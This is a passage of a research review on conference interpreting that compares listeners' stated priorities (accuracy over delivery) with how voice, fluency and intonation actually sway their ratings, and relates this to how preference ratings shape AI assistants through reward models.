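# Do users' stated priorities predict how they rate real output? Evidence from interpreting, and what it means for AI assistants

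## How interpreting is judged and what is being compared

In simultaneous interpreting, an interpreter translates aloud while the speaker is still talking. At a conference, the interpreter sits in a soundproof booth with a view of the room, hears the speaker through headphones and talks into a microphone. The delegates who need that language listen on headphones. European Union institutions use simultaneous interpreting more than any other mode. The main alternative is consecutive interpreting, where the interpreter takes notes and speaks after the speaker has stopped, so meetings take longer.

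Since 1986, researchers have used two methods to study what makes an interpretation good. Some hand out questionnaires about what matters in interpreting generally, and others ask people to score an interpretation they have just heard. In the questionnaires, users say accuracy matters most and the voice matters little, yet in several experiments listeners marked down accurate work because the delivery was dull or halting.

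People who use AI assistants may well do the same, and their ratings help shape the assistant. Whether findings about interpreting apply to AI assistants depends first on how similar the two situations are.

### What the listener can check

Delegates usually listen to an interpreter because they don't understand the speaker, so they can't tell whether a confident interpreter has turned fifteen per cent into fifty. Kurz (2001), in *Conference Interpreting*, collects the arguments that this makes listeners poor judges. Daniel Gile, one of the researchers she cites, held that delegates can assess the packaging of an interpretation but have trouble assessing its fidelity. He added that they often listen closely only to the parts that concern them and judge the rest by its packaging, so interpreters who think they did a poor job may still get surprisingly good marks. Some listeners also judge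 too harshly, blaming the interpreter when the speaker is muddled.

Some audiences can understand the original speech. Kurz mentions a study of seminars in Finland whose participants very often understood English and used the interpretation as a support, much as people use subtitles. In other cases, even the interpreter may not understand the original. The International Association of Conference Interpreters (AIIC) describes "relay" in its *Glossary*, where an interpreter who doesn't know Dutch works from a colleague's French or German version of the Dutch speech.

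Professional interpreters know how much they need the original speech to judge an interpretation. In *Survey on quality and role*, Pöchhacker and Zwischenberger (2010) asked AIIC members to score a one-minute recording of an interpreter. Of the 704 respondents, 567 gave a score. Some of the others had technical trouble, and some objected that it was unfair or impossible to judge a colleague without hearing the speech.

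Someone who asks an AI assistant to summarise a contract they haven't read, or to explain a blood test, is often in the same position as a delegate listening to an interpreter. They get smooth prose, but checking it would take the knowledge they lacked when they asked. Unlike the delegate, they can reread the answer, look up a claim or run the code. For researchers, though, interpreting is easier to check, because they can always compare an interpretation with the original speech, while an assistant's answer to an open question may have no comparable source.

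### The criteria

Most surveys draw on a list that Hildegund Bühler put to professional interpreters in 1986. Kurz took eight of the criteria to conference delegates, and Pöchhacker and Zwischenberger later used eleven, among them lively intonation. In all three surveys respondents marked each criterion on a four-step scale running from very or highly important down to unimportant or irrelevant. The nine that matter most for comparing surveys with ratings are these:

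| Criterion | Meaning | What a listener needs in order to judge it |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy ("sense consistency" or "fidelity" in the surveys) | The interpretation means what the speech meant | The original |
| Completeness | The interpretation omits nothing of substance | The original |
| Terminology | The interpreter uses the right technical terms | Knowledge of the field |
| Logical cohesion | The sentences hang together as an argument | The interpretation alone, though a fault may be the speaker's |
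| Grammar | The sentences are correct | Command of the language |
| Fluency | The speech flows, with few pauses, fillers or restarts | Hearing it |
| Intonation | The pitch rises and falls in a lively way | Hearing it |
| Voice | The voice is pleasant | Hearing it |
| Accent | The interpreter sounds like a native speaker | Hearing it |

Researchers sort these criteria into content, which is what the interpreter conveys, and delivery (many call it "form"), which is how the interpreter conveys it. Accuracy, completeness and cohesion are content, while voice, intonation and accent are delivery. Terminology is harder to place. Pöchhacker and Zwischenberger classify it as form, but Bühler had argued that nobody can render a message faithfully without the right terms. That is a good reason to count it as content, since a doctor who hears the wrong drug name, for example, has the wrong information.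 Grammar falls somewhere between the two, because an error may change the meaning or only affect how the speech sounds.

Fluency is hard to classify as either content or delivery. Pradas Macías and Sánchez Santa-Bárbara (2023), in *Same interpretation*, argue that it is both, because listeners hear pauses and hesitations as features of the speech, and those pauses also seem to affect what they make of the content. A three-second silence in the middle of a clause is a matter of delivery, but it also splits the clause and may suggest that the interpreter has lost track of what the speaker is saying. Delia Chiaro and Giuseppe Nocella found the same ambiguity when they had 286 interpreters rank the criteria. In their plot of which criteria people ranked alike, fluency was by itself between the content criteria at one end and style, voice and accent at the other. This report groups fluency with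 delivery, but an experiment that adds pauses may also affect how listeners judge the content.

Researchers use the labels for these criteria loosely. In *Quality Research Revisited*, Pöchhacker notes that Chiaro and Nocella once use "intonation" to mean fluency. He also reanalysed Kurz's questionnaires from two conferences where delegates could answer in English or German. Those who used the English form rated completeness as significantly more important than those who used the German form, which asked about "complete rendition of the original". He suggests the wording only as a possible cause. But if wording can change stated priorities, small differences between criteria in these surveys are not very reliable.

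### Four quantities

A *stated priority* is how important a person says a criterion is, with no particular interpretation in mind. Interpreting researchers usually call it an "expectation", which is confusing because the word also means a forecast. For example, the politics and sociology students surveyed by Pradas Macías and Sánchez Santa-Bárbara expected interpreters to sound monotonous, more so than interpreting students did, but this was a forecast rather than something they wanted.

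A *criterion rating* is the score a person gives to one property of an interpretation, such as its voice or accuracy. An *overall rating* is the score for that interpretation as a whole. *Effective weight* is how much the overall rating changes when one real property of the interpretation changes and everything else stays the same.

A criterion's weight is how much it affects the overall rating, and people easily mistake a high rating on a criterion for a high weight. Suppose a delegate gives an interpreter 5 out of 5 for voice, 3 for accuracy and 3 overall. The 5 means that she liked the voice. To find out whether it affected her overall mark, someone would have to play her the same words in a drab voice. If her mark for voice then drops to 2 but her overall mark stays at 3, the voice had no effective weight for her. If her overall mark also falls to 2, the voice did count. Her original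 5 is the same in both cases, so it doesn't show how much weight the voice had.

Pöchhacker and Zwischenberger measured both stated priority and effective weight in the same group. Of their interpreters, 88% called accuracy very important and 28% said the same of lively intonation. Each interpreter was randomly assigned to hear either a lively or a monotonous version of the one-minute recording. The lively version averaged 3.84 out of 6 and the monotonous one 3.68. Intonation therefore had a small effective weight of 0.16 points in this test, in which professionals listened for one minute.

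Changing one property can also change the rating of another that stayed the same. This is called *spillover*. In *Quality Assessment and Intonation in Simultaneous Interpreting*, Collados Aís (2016) describes an earlier test of hers in which 18 people scored two versions of one interpretation that differed only in intonation. In the group that heard the livelier version first, the monotonous one scored 3.11 points lower for intonation on a five-point scale and 1.56 lower overall. Its accuracy score fell by only 0.17, and it didn't fall at all in the group that heard the versions in the opposite order. These listeners marked the interpreter down without concluding that she had got the speech wrong, but 18 people are too few to do much more than illustrate that distinction.

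The gap between 0.16 and 1.56 is a reason for caution about effective weights, which apply only to a particular change in a particular setting. The scales and the listeners differed between the two results, and the degree of monotony very probably did too. To say that delivery outweighs accuracy, a researcher has to decide how flat a voice is a fair match for how many mistakes, and there is no natural way to equate the two.

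As a shortcut, many studies check which criterion ratings correlate with high overall ratings. Pradas Macías and Sánchez Santa-Bárbara did this with 116 students and found that five groups of criteria accounted for 68% of the variation in overall scores. They conclude that form matters more than content, but their data can't support that because accuracy never varied. Every student heard the same interpretation, except that for half of them the pitch was shifted to make the female interpreter sound male. Students who liked the interpreter may also have given higher ratings on every criterion. And the strongest predictor was a group called "perception", which includes how faithful the interpretation seemed.

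### Reward

Kurz judges quality by customer satisfaction, using a formula from marketing in which quality equals the service a customer receives minus the service they expected. By that measure, an interpreter who leaves out a paragraph has still given good service if the delegate never notices. Kurz grants that clients may not always know what is good for them, but she thinks interpreters should still try to meet their expectations, and explain themselves when an expectation is unreasonable.

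The more tangible reward for an interpreter is being hired again, and often someone other than the listener decides that. Pöchhacker (2001), in *Quality Assessment in Conference and Community Interpreting*, distinguishes the listener from the speaker, the interpreter's colleagues and the client who commissions and pays for the work. He found that researchers had paid very little attention to the client. An exception was a survey of local court judges in Vienna, who hire court interpreters themselves. The survey asked which factors would make them hire someone again, including smooth communication and fees.

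With an AI assistant the reward is a number, and the developer uses it directly. In a common method, people see two answers to the same request and choose the better one. Developers then train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. It gives each answer a score *r*, and the usual formula sets the probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B at

1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B)))),

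so that equal scores mean an even chance. Training then adjusts the assistant, step by step, to produce answers that score higher. Human choices are only one source of reward. For mathematics and code, developers can often reward answers that pass an automatic check.

Suppose raters see many pairs of equally accurate answers and pick the warmer one six times in ten. The scores that fit those choices are higher for the warmer answer by the natural logarithm of 0.6/0.4, about 0.4, so training will make the assistant warmer. This will happen even if every rater told a survey that tone is unimportant. Their survey answers have an effect only if somebody records them in a preference specification, a written account of what the assistant's output should be like, and uses it. Otherwise, training on choices follows the raters' effective weights, including any they would disown.

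### Three views of the mismatch

On the *stated-priority view*, users mean what they say, and their ratings follow accuracy whenever interpretations differ enough in accuracy for users to notice. On the *delivery view*, delivery affects ratings more than accuracy does, whatever users say beforehand. On the *checking view*, users want accuracy but can't observe it, so they judge it by delivery.

These views differ most on what happens when listeners can check the interpreting, for example with a transcript or because they know the speaker's language. The checking view implies that accuracy should then count more in their ratings and delivery less, while the delivery view implies little change.

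Another test is to compare how listeners rate a lively interpretation with mistakes and a dull one without them. If the stated-priority view is right, they will rate the dull one higher, provided the mistakes are serious. If the delivery view is right, all listeners will rate the lively one higher. If the checking view is right, only listeners who can't spot the mistakes will do so.

Poor delivery may also spill over into accuracy ratings. If people treat a halting voice as evidence of error, those ratings should fall when only the voice gets worse. If the stated-priority view is right, they should stay the same. The delivery view is compatible with either result, since a listener can dislike a performance and still accept that the words were right.

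All three views leave open whether listeners are wrong to reward delivery at all. If people understand and remember more of a speech when the interpreter delivers it well, even a listener who cares only about the information has good reason to mark down a dull voice. Finding out whether delivery has this effect requires a comprehension test, which measures what listeners learned, because ratings record only what they thought of the interpreter.

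## The case for trusting what users say they want

Service companies usually ask their customers what they want, and Kurz argues that conference interpreters should do the same. Her argument is the best foundation for the stated-priority view because it explains why anyone interested in quality should survey users about what they want.

### Service delivered minus service expected

Kurz's formula subtracts the service customers expected from the service they received, and builds on a marketing textbook by Kotler and Armstrong. Customers are dissatisfied if the service falls short of their expectations, satisfied if it meets them and delighted if it exceeds them.

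An interpreter's job is to help particular people follow a particular speaker, and different people expect different things. Kurz thinks a doctor would probably want one thing from an interpreter at a medical congress and another from an interpreter who helps in interviews with patients. Clients also often judge cheap interpreting differently from expensive interpreting. So the same performance can be good for one audience and poor for another. A researcher who only counts the mistakes in a transcript measures the performance but not what users expected of it, which Kurz thinks misses the point. But she also says users' perception can never be the sole criterion.

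Gabriele Mack and Lorella Cattaruzza came close to putting numbers into the formula. At five meetings they asked 58 Italian participants to score the interpreting they had heard on six criteria, and then to say how important each criterion was. De Gregoris, in *The limits of expectations vs. assessment questionnaire-based surveys on simultaneous interpreting quality*, gives the averages on a five-point scale:

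| Criterion | Score for what they heard | Importance | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpreter well informed | 4.2 | 4.3 | −0.1 |
| Easy to follow | 4.2 | 4.1 | +0.1 |
| Accurate | 3.8 | 4.1 | −0.3 |
| Pleasant rhythm | 4.2 | 3.9 | +0.3 |
| Fluent | 4.1 | 3.8 | +0.3 |
| Correct terminology | 3.8 | 4.5 | −0.7 |

On these figures, the interpreters were a little more fluent than the participants needed, but their terminology was well below what the participants wanted. The shortfall is much harder to see from the first column alone, because all its scores are between 3.8 and 4.2. An interpreter deciding what to work on would learn more from the differences.

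The problem with this subtraction is that the second column shows how important people thought each criterion was, not the level of service they expected. A delegate may think terminology is vital and give it a 5, while expecting the interpreter to manage only a 3. The formula should then use the 3, which the questionnaire didn't record. Kurz also treats importance as expectation when she compares delegates' importance scores with the higher ones that interpreters gave, and suggests that interpreters who met their own standards would have exceeded the delegates' expectations.

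Importance scores are still useful because the formula doesn't include how much each shortfall matters. Suppose an interpreter is 0.7 points short on terminology and 0.3 points better than necessary on rhythm. The obvious way to decide whether the delegate is better or worse off overall is to ask delegates which of the two they care about more. The stated-priority view uses the importance scores as weights and predicts that people's overall ratings will roughly follow those weights.

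### What users asked for

Kurz carried out her first survey in 1989, with 47 doctors at a medical conference. She suspected other audiences might answer differently, so she gave the same questionnaire to two more groups: 29 engineers who were attending a quality-control conference, and 48 people at a meeting of the Council of Europe. The table shows the average importance of each criterion on a scale from 1 (lowest) to 4 (highest). The last column comes from a later survey of people who worked in television.

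| Criterion | Doctors (47) | Engineers (29) | Council of Europe (48) | Television (19) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 3.6 | 3.7 | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| Terminology | 3.4 | 3.1 | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| Logical cohesion | 3.6 | 3.1 | 3.3 | 3.7 |
| Completeness | 3.0 | 2.9 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Fluency | 2.9 | 3.0 | 3.2 | 3.3 |
| Pleasant voice | 2.6 | 2.4 | 2.4 | 3.5 |
| Grammar | 2.4 | 2.0 | 2.7 | 2.8 |
| Native accent | 2.3 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 2.8 |

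(De Gregoris prints the television figure for completeness as 3.53, but only 2.53 fits the average and the last place he gives with it.)

The three conference audiences' average scores for accuracy differ by less than 0.1. *What Every Client Wants?* (Downie, 2015) ranks the criteria within each group, which avoids the problem that some groups give higher scores for everything. In every group, accuracy, terminology and cohesion were in the top four, and voice, grammar and accent were the bottom three.

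These delegates gave the voice average importance scores of 2.4 to 2.6, about halfway between "less important" and "important". Someone who answered this way could take a point off for a dreary voice without contradicting that answer. Ratings contradict stated priorities only if users penalize poor delivery heavily compared with getting the speech wrong.

Other researchers found much the same order with different people and different questions. Marrone surveyed the audience, mostly students, at a lecture on constitutional law that was interpreted consecutively from German into Italian. The 87 respondents gave 216 points to complete transmission of the message, 165 to style and terminology, and 137 to intonation and delivery. The sum is very close to the total if each person gave three points to their first choice, two to their second and one to their third. If Marrone scored the replies that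 way, delivery's average rank was about midway between second and last, so quite a few people must have ranked it above at least one of the other two.

In Poland, Kopczynski questioned 57 people who had used interpreters at conferences or negotiations: 20 from the humanities, 23 from science and technology and 14 diplomats. He asked them to rank their three main priorities. According to Downie, between 70% and 80% of each group put detailed content first, and at least 60% put precise terminology second. They agreed much less about the third priority, with some choosing style, some grammar and some fluency.

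Kopczynski also asked what irritated people. Both speakers and listeners named wrong terminology first. Speakers then named inexact rendering of their content, while listeners named unfinished sentences and then bad grammar. Speakers know what they said and care whether it gets through. Listeners have to put up with unfinished sentences, which they can notice without knowing the original.

The largest of these surveys is Moser's *Expectations of users of conference interpretation*, which AIIC paid for. More than 90 interpreters carried out 201 interviews at 84 meetings around the world, using both open and closed questions. The expectation delegates most often raised unprompted was faithfulness to the original. They cared little about accent. Because the interviewers were interpreters, some delegates may have been polite to them. The survey also averaged fewer than three interviews per meeting,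 so it can't show much about any one audience.

Users differed a good deal in what they wanted besides accuracy. The engineers rated the importance of grammar at 2.0, while the Council of Europe delegates rated it at 2.7. Those delegates also put terminology first, slightly ahead of accuracy, and rated completeness about half a point higher than the doctors and engineers did. Moser's interviewees mostly preferred an interpreter who focused on the essentials to one who tried to include everything, although those under 30 cared more about completeness. The interviewees cared more about terminology at technical meetings than at general ones.

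People may also agree that accuracy matters without agreeing on what it is. In *User Expectation Surveys*, Diriker interviewed 13 listeners at a two-day conference on politics and philosophy in Turkey. Seven said they expected the interpreters to convey the original meaning, much as Kurz's delegates had. When she asked what they meant by that, two said a summary would do, and one of these didn't mind if the interpreter skipped parts, because the main ideas would be repeated. Others thought the meaning depended on getting every term right. A political activist wanted the interpreters to convey the feeling behind the concepts, and a member of a spiritual community wanted them to convey the philosopher's spiritual world.

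These listeners also disagreed about terminology. One was annoyed that the interpreters had used a Turkish word for the German philosophical term *Ereignis*, while another thought translating German concepts was good for thinking in Turkish. On a questionnaire, all of them might have rated both accuracy and terminology "very important". Someone who read the results would learn that the listeners cared about accuracy, but not whether a summary would satisfy them.

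### Whether the answers fit the setting

If people are thinking about what they need when they state their priorities, those priorities should change when they use interpreting for something different. People who rank accuracy first only because it is the respectable answer would presumably give much the same answers everywhere.

The television survey is the clearest sign that users' stated priorities reflect their needs. De Gregoris reports that Kurz and Pöchhacker questioned 19 representatives of Austrian and German television organisations about the interpreting of live broadcasts. The representatives still put accuracy first and cohesion second, but they ranked a pleasant voice third, scoring it 3.5 out of 4, compared with about 2.5 from the conference audiences. They ranked completeness last, while the Council of Europe delegates had ranked it third. These priorities suit broadcasting,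 because viewers at home are used to professional presenters and can change channels. They probably won't miss a subordinate clause that the interpreter leaves out, but a delegate who has to negotiate over a text might.

The 19 people in this survey, however, worked for organisations that broadcast interpreting. They were judging what would be suitable for viewers, so their answers show what a client wants. The survey did not collect viewers' own opinions.

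Russo combined two surveys, with 195 replies, from Italian film festivals where interpreters translated the dialogue live. At one festival professionals worked from English, and at the other interpreting students worked from Spanish. Both audiences rated conveying the general content of the dialogue as most important and fluency second. They rated a separate item, complete dialogue with every detail, as less important. Someone watching a film can follow much of the story from the pictures, so it is reasonable to want the gist without long hesitations. However, the audiences answered these questions after rating the interpreting they had just heard, and that experience may have affected what they said they wanted.

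Participants in the Finnish seminars, many of whom understood English, even ranked fluency slightly above accuracy. That fits their situation too, since they could get the meaning from the speaker if necessary. But Diriker points out that Vuorikoski, who ran the survey, had left out agreement with the original message because she thought everyone would take it for granted. The survey did include "accurate", but participants may have taken it to mean something narrower, such as getting the details right.

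Kurz (2002), in *Conference interpretation*, concludes from differences like these that context matters and that different groups of users have different priorities. The other surveys only partly support this. Moser found that the main priorities stayed largely the same across types of meeting. Vuorikoski found large differences between people in the same audience, so knowing that someone is an engineer, for example, is a weak guide to what that person wants.

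Still, the changes are hard to explain if people were only repeating a slogan. Voice rises by about a point in television, and completeness falls by about a point between the Council of Europe and television. These are large changes on a 1-to-4 scale, even with groups this small.

### Delegates who marked delivery down

The evidence so far covers only what people say they want. For the stated-priority view to be right, their ratings have to agree with it, and one early field study suggests that they sometimes do. Gile (1990), in *L'évaluation de la qualité de l'interprétation par les délégués*, asked delegates at a French and English conference on genetic ophthalmology to rate each aspect of the interpreting they had heard as very poor, poor, medium, good or very good. Of the 23 who replied, 18 were French speakers and 5 were English-speaking Americans.

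| What they judged | Poor | Medium | Good | Very good |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall quality | – | 9% | 45% | 45% |
| Fidelity | – | 9% | 50% | 41% |
| Quality of language | – | 14% | 45% | 41% |
| Terminology | – | 18% | 50% | 32% |
| Voice and delivery | 9% | 22% | 43% | 26% |

If "very good" counts as 5 and "very poor" as 1, overall quality averages about 4.4 and fidelity about 4.3, but voice and delivery only 3.9. The overall score is close to the fidelity score, as we would expect if these people meant it when they said that content matters most. The difference is sharper among the French speakers. All five Americans gave the top mark for everything, so only one French speaker can have rated the delivery very good, while five gave the top mark for overall quality. The French speakers evidently didn't much like the delivery but didn't lower their overall ratings because of it. Gile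 suggested that scientists and engineers might be less sensitive to voice, rhythm and intonation than other audiences.

He also warned that it was difficult to draw conclusions from his results, and the study has two limitations besides the number of replies. Most delegates thought the delivery was good, so the study shows at most that people forgave a small weakness. They might have rated a really monotonous interpreter lower. Also, no one heard the same interpretation with better delivery, so the study can't show how much the weak delivery lowered the interpreters' ratings.

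The opinions of Gile's delegates show that weak delivery does not always lower people's opinion of an interpretation. The delegates had come to learn about their own field, and interpreting errors would have affected them directly. In that respect they are closer to ordinary users than students listening to a recording in a classroom.

### What people mention in interviews

Moser's interviews provide the first sign that closed questionnaires may understate how much people care about delivery. His team counted each time people mentioned something they wanted from an interpreter, and sorted the mentions into four categories. De Gregoris reports 141 mentions of content, 93 of voice, 89 of keeping up with the speaker and 89 of rhetorical skills, which include clear expression, complete sentences and an absence of hesitation. Content made up only about a third of the 412 mentions. People mentioned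 voice two thirds as often as content, although Kurz's conference audiences had ranked it sixth or seventh out of eight.

The way the remarks were collected and counted may explain some of this. If one person mentioned the voice three times, that counted as three remarks. The interviewers also asked directly about monotonous speech, long pauses, "ums and ahs" and accents, which was bound to produce more remarks about delivery.

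But the categories also covered different things. Kurz asked about a "pleasant voice" and had no item for intonation, while Moser's voice category included whether the interpreter sounded lively and spoke clearly. A delegate who didn't care about a beautiful voice but couldn't bear a monotone couldn't say so on Kurz's form. Moser's interviewees thought a lively voice was important and found monotonous delivery irritating.

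Users' answers also depend on whether a researcher asks what is important or what is annoying. A delegate who takes accuracy for granted may still name it as most important, then spend the rest of the interview complaining that the interpreter stops in the middle of sentences. Both answers can be sincere. Someone who defends the stated-priority view can accept this and ask better questions, with intonation on the list and room for complaints. But it is then harder to maintain that users think delivery barely matters. These interviews also don't measure how many points an accurate interpreter would lose for speaking in a monotone.

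## The case that delivery decides ratings

In the 1990s Ángela Collados Aís of the University of Granada tested how much speaking in a monotone lowers an accurate interpreter's ratings. She had people rate a lively version and a flat version of the same interpretation, and a third version that was lively but wrong. She and the research group she coordinated have argued that people call intonation unimportant but give lower ratings to interpreters who speak in a monotone.

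That claim is weaker than the delivery view, because delivery could matter more than people admit and still matter less than accuracy. Only a few results bear on the delivery view itself, and the best known is easy to misread.

### Lively and wrong against dull and right

Collados Aís published the experiment in *La evaluación de la calidad en interpretación simultánea* (1998). She first used a questionnaire to ask law lecturers and professional interpreters about their priorities. According to *La incidencia de las primeras impresiones en la evaluación de la calidad* (García Becerra, 2012), the lecturers ranked accuracy first, followed by logical cohesion, completeness, terminology, fluency, diction and style. Intonation came eighth out of ten, ahead of only voice and accent. The interpreters ranked the same three criteria last.

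According to García Becerra, this questionnaire worded the criteria negatively, so the lecturers presumably had to say how much monotonous intonation would matter, rather than how much they wanted a lively voice. Unlike Kurz's delegates, they apparently had a chance to object to a monotone, but they still put intonation near the bottom.

Collados Aís then prepared three videos of an interpreted speech on a legal subject:

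- an accurate interpretation with lively intonation
- an equally accurate one with monotonous intonation
- a lively one in which she had planted errors that changed the meaning

Three groups of lecturers and interpreters each rated a different version. Collados Aís seems to describe the same experiment in *Efectos de la entonación monótona sobre la recuperación de la información* (2001), where she reports 42 lecturers in law, political science and sociology and 15 professional interpreters. If she divided them evenly, 14 lecturers and 5 interpreters heard each version.

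According to Kurz, people generally rated the lively interpretation with errors higher than the accurate but monotonous one. Errico's review of research on interpreting quality, *La calidad en interpretación*, adds that the listeners didn't detect the errors, although they were specialists in the subject. Collados Aís (2016) recalls in *Evaluación de la calidad y entonación del intérprete de simultánea* that the monotonous voice also greatly lowered the ratings of all the other criteria, including accuracy, and of how reliable and professional the interpreter seemed.

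The two accurate versions give the cleanest comparison because they differed only in intonation. The gap between their overall ratings is the effective weight of that difference. One version was also rated less accurate than the other, which is spillover from intonation.

Researchers more often cite the comparison between the lively version with errors and the dull version without them. Listeners rated the lively version higher, but they never noticed its errors, so their ratings don't show that they prefer a good voice to an accurate account of the speech. To test that preference, a researcher would have to point out the mistakes before asking for the ratings.

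In this test, planted errors lowered the interpreter's ratings less than a flat voice did. That result is a problem for anyone who uses ratings to find accurate interpreters, but we can infer much less from it about what the listeners cared about.

It is also unclear how large the difference was. Kurz and Errico report which version was rated higher but give no scores, and in groups this small a few generous raters can shift an average. The lively version wasn't especially lively, either. When Collados Aís reexamined the ratings of the accurate lively version, she found that intonation had scored lower than any other criterion. The monotonous version must have sounded very drab to do noticeably worse. She also failed to confirm the effect when she later repeated the study with similar lecturers. Errico points out that people in a laboratory may not react as delegates do at a real conference,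 where delegates have their own reasons for listening.

### Why people might underrate intonation

People put intonation low on their lists of priorities, even though a flat voice can lower their ratings this much. Collados Aís (2016), in *La entonación monótona y la calidad de la interpretación simultánea*, thinks the lists themselves may partly explain this, because someone who sees intonation on the same page as accuracy may feel intimidated into giving it a low score.

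She therefore gave 15 lecturers at the University of Jaén a questionnaire solely about intonation. Their answers suggested that monotony was common in simultaneous interpreting and that it affected both whether the meaning of the speech came across and the listeners' state of mind. Law lecturers in an earlier pilot study had mentioned boredom and loss of attention.

A questionnaire about a single criterion can't show how people would weigh it against others, and it prompts them to think of reasons why it matters. But this prompting does suggest why intonation might score low on a list of criteria. A lecturer who values a lively voice only because it helps her follow the speech may give full marks to accuracy and few to intonation. Her low score would be sincere, but it would poorly predict how she would rate a monotonous interpreter.

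### Halting speech and the fidelity score

In a pilot study published in 2003, Garzone asked the same people for both their priorities and their ratings. De Gregoris reports that Garzone recruited 16 professionals, eight of them doctors and most of the others engineers. They used a scale from 1 to 10, which Italians know from school. They first scored the importance of four criteria, with accuracy worded as "fidelity to source text" so that laypeople would understand it.

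They then listened to two interpretations of the same speech. Tape A was correct, fluent and pleasant to listen to. For Tape B, another interpreter recorded a new version with an improved translation, but added hesitations and made the rhythm and intonation erratic. These are the average scores:

| Criterion | Stated importance | Tape A (smooth) | Tape B (halting) | Fall from A to B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
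| Fidelity | 8.93 | 8.62 | 5.36 | 3.26 |
| Coherence | 8.68 | 8.99 | 5.75 | 3.24 |
| Pleasant voice | 6.18 | 8.18 | 5.99 | 2.19 |
| Fluency | 5.87 | 8.61 | 4.37 | 4.24 |

(De Gregoris prints 5.57 for the coherence of Tape B. But the doctors averaged 6.00 and the others 5.50, which makes 5.75, so someone probably swapped two digits.)

The translation on Tape B was at least as accurate as the one on Tape A, yet its fidelity score was more than three points lower. This spillover is clear and far larger than in Collados Aís's test with 18 people, where the accuracy score barely moved. The fidelity score fell further than the voice score, even though the voice belonged to a different person.

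Garzone didn't ask for an overall rating, so we can't calculate from her figures how much fluency actually counted towards one. But we can roughly estimate the overall marks the participants would have given if they had kept to their stated priorities. Averaging each tape's four scores, weighted by the importance the participants gave each criterion, gives 8.6 for Tape A and 5.4 for Tape B. If the scores for fidelity and coherence had stayed at their Tape A level, Tape B would have got 7.3. About 60% of the fall therefore comes from these two content criteria, whose scores were lowered by the halting delivery.

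So a listener could care most about accuracy, as she said, and still rate the halting interpreter much lower, because the delivery would make her believe that the interpreter had got the speech wrong. Her stated priorities would describe how she weighed her impressions of the interpretation, but they would not reliably predict which interpreter she rated higher. Garzone's results are therefore better evidence that people struggle to rate accuracy than that their stated priorities are insincere.

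Garzone was more suspicious of the priorities. After brief follow-up interviews with the participants, she concluded that their scores for voice and fluency were "ideologically biased" because they rested on the idea that content is what really counts. This may also be true, since a person can give the respectable answer about fluency and still mistake hesitation for error. Garzone suggested that the halting version seemed less faithful because it was either harder to follow or sounded less reliable.

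The fidelity score fell in both halves of her small sample, by 2.9 points among the doctors and 3.6 among the others. A bigger weakness than the sample size is that Tape B differed from Tape A in several ways. It had a different speaker, hesitations, odd intonation and some new wording, so nobody can say how much the hesitations alone lowered the score. Every participant also heard both tapes. If Tape A always came first, the contrast would have made Tape B sound worse than it would have on its own.

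De Gregoris also points out that in several studies, people gave delivery criteria higher scores when they rated a real interpretation than when they stated how important those criteria were. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because a high rating for a criterion doesn't mean that people gave it a high weight. Garzone's participants, for example, gave fluency 5.87 for importance and 8.61 on Tape A, but the same people gave it 4.37 on Tape B. Fluency surely didn't become half as important to them between tapes.

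### What listeners think swayed them

People who can't predict what will influence their ratings might still be able to report it afterwards. An unpublished master's dissertation that Catana wrote at the University of Bologna in 2005 gives some reason to doubt this. De Gregoris summarises it. The participants were 30 master's students of interpreting, in three groups of ten, and they listened to an interpretation from Spanish into Italian. All of them heard a neutral control version, and each group also heard one of these:

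- a monotonous version, read by someone who wasn't an interpreter
- a version with neutral intonation, read by a professional interpreter
- a version by the same professional with neutral intonation but the open and closed sounds of *e* and *o* reversed, which is a mistake in standard Italian

The monotonous reading lowered the students' ratings of overall quality. It also made the interpreter seem less professional, less credible and less engaging, and the students thought they had understood less.

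Catana then asked the students to rank the features that had influenced their overall rating. The group that heard the monotone put fluency and correct terminology first, followed by style. They described the intonation as monotonous when she asked about it directly, but they didn't name it among the main reasons for their rating.

If the readers all worked from the same text, as they seem to have done, terminology can't explain why the monotonous version was rated lower. The students who named it may have thought less of the terms because of the voice, or they may have picked a reason that sounded professional. They may also have named it because the terms were good and kept their ratings from falling further. Fluency is a more plausible reason for the lower ratings, since someone who doesn't interpret for a living may have read less smoothly.

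The students who heard the wrong vowels did better at identifying what had influenced them. They put the general sense first, with pleasant voice, intonation and diction next. So people sometimes notice how delivery affects their ratings. Monotony may be harder to single out because it affects every sentence, while a mispronounced vowel is a distinct mistake that a listener can point to. This explanation is only a guess, since each group had just ten students.

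### First impressions and the order of hearing

García Becerra, whose doctoral thesis Collados Aís supervised, studied how listeners perceive the interpreter as a person. She asked university lecturers, students of translation and interpreting, and Facebook users to rate recordings of a male and a female interpreter and describe their impressions of each. All three groups considered both interpreters skilled, but they found the man inexpressive and insecure and the woman expressive and self-confident. They rated the woman higher.

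The lecturers and Facebook users had stated much the same priorities as the people in earlier surveys. The students, however, rated delivery as even more important than fidelity, so a high effective weight for delivery would be unsurprising for them.

Many participants admitted that their first impression had influenced their overall rating. García Becerra also found correlations suggesting that this impression was based on delivery. She thinks that sounding skilled and confident may therefore raise an interpreter's scores for fidelity and content, and that sounding insecure may lower them.

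This fits the spillover in Garzone's study, but it is weaker evidence. The man and the woman recorded different words, so their interpretations may have differed in content as well as delivery. The influence could also run the other way, since a listener who finds an interpretation clear and sensible may decide that the interpreter sounds confident. And the students in Catana's study who said that first impressions swayed them may not have explained their own ratings very accurately.

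García Becerra's analysis also suggested that the order in which people heard the recordings affected their impressions. In Collados Aís's test with 18 people, the monotonous interpretation scored 0.78 points lower overall, on a five-point scale, when people heard it after the lively one than when they heard it first. The lively interpretation got the same overall score in either position. A delegate may hear several interpreters in one session, so a dull interpreter could be rated lower because she followed a lively colleague.

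García Becerra also proposes that delivery has to reach a minimum standard before people can appreciate anything else about an interpretation. This would explain why Gile's delegates forgave slightly weak delivery, while Garzone's participants, who gave the halting tape less than half marks for fluency, lost faith in the whole interpretation.

If García Becerra is right, delivery doesn't have a single effective weight, because its effect on the overall rating depends on how good it already is. Improving a voice from dreadful to adequate could raise the rating a great deal, while improving it from adequate to excellent could add very little. Users would then find it hard to say how important intonation is, and someone who has only heard competent interpreters could reasonably say that it hardly matters. García Becerra hasn't shown where the minimum lies, and experiments that compare one good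 version with one bad one can't find it. Finding it would take several versions of the same interpretation, each a little flatter than the last.

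## The case that users want accuracy but cannot check it

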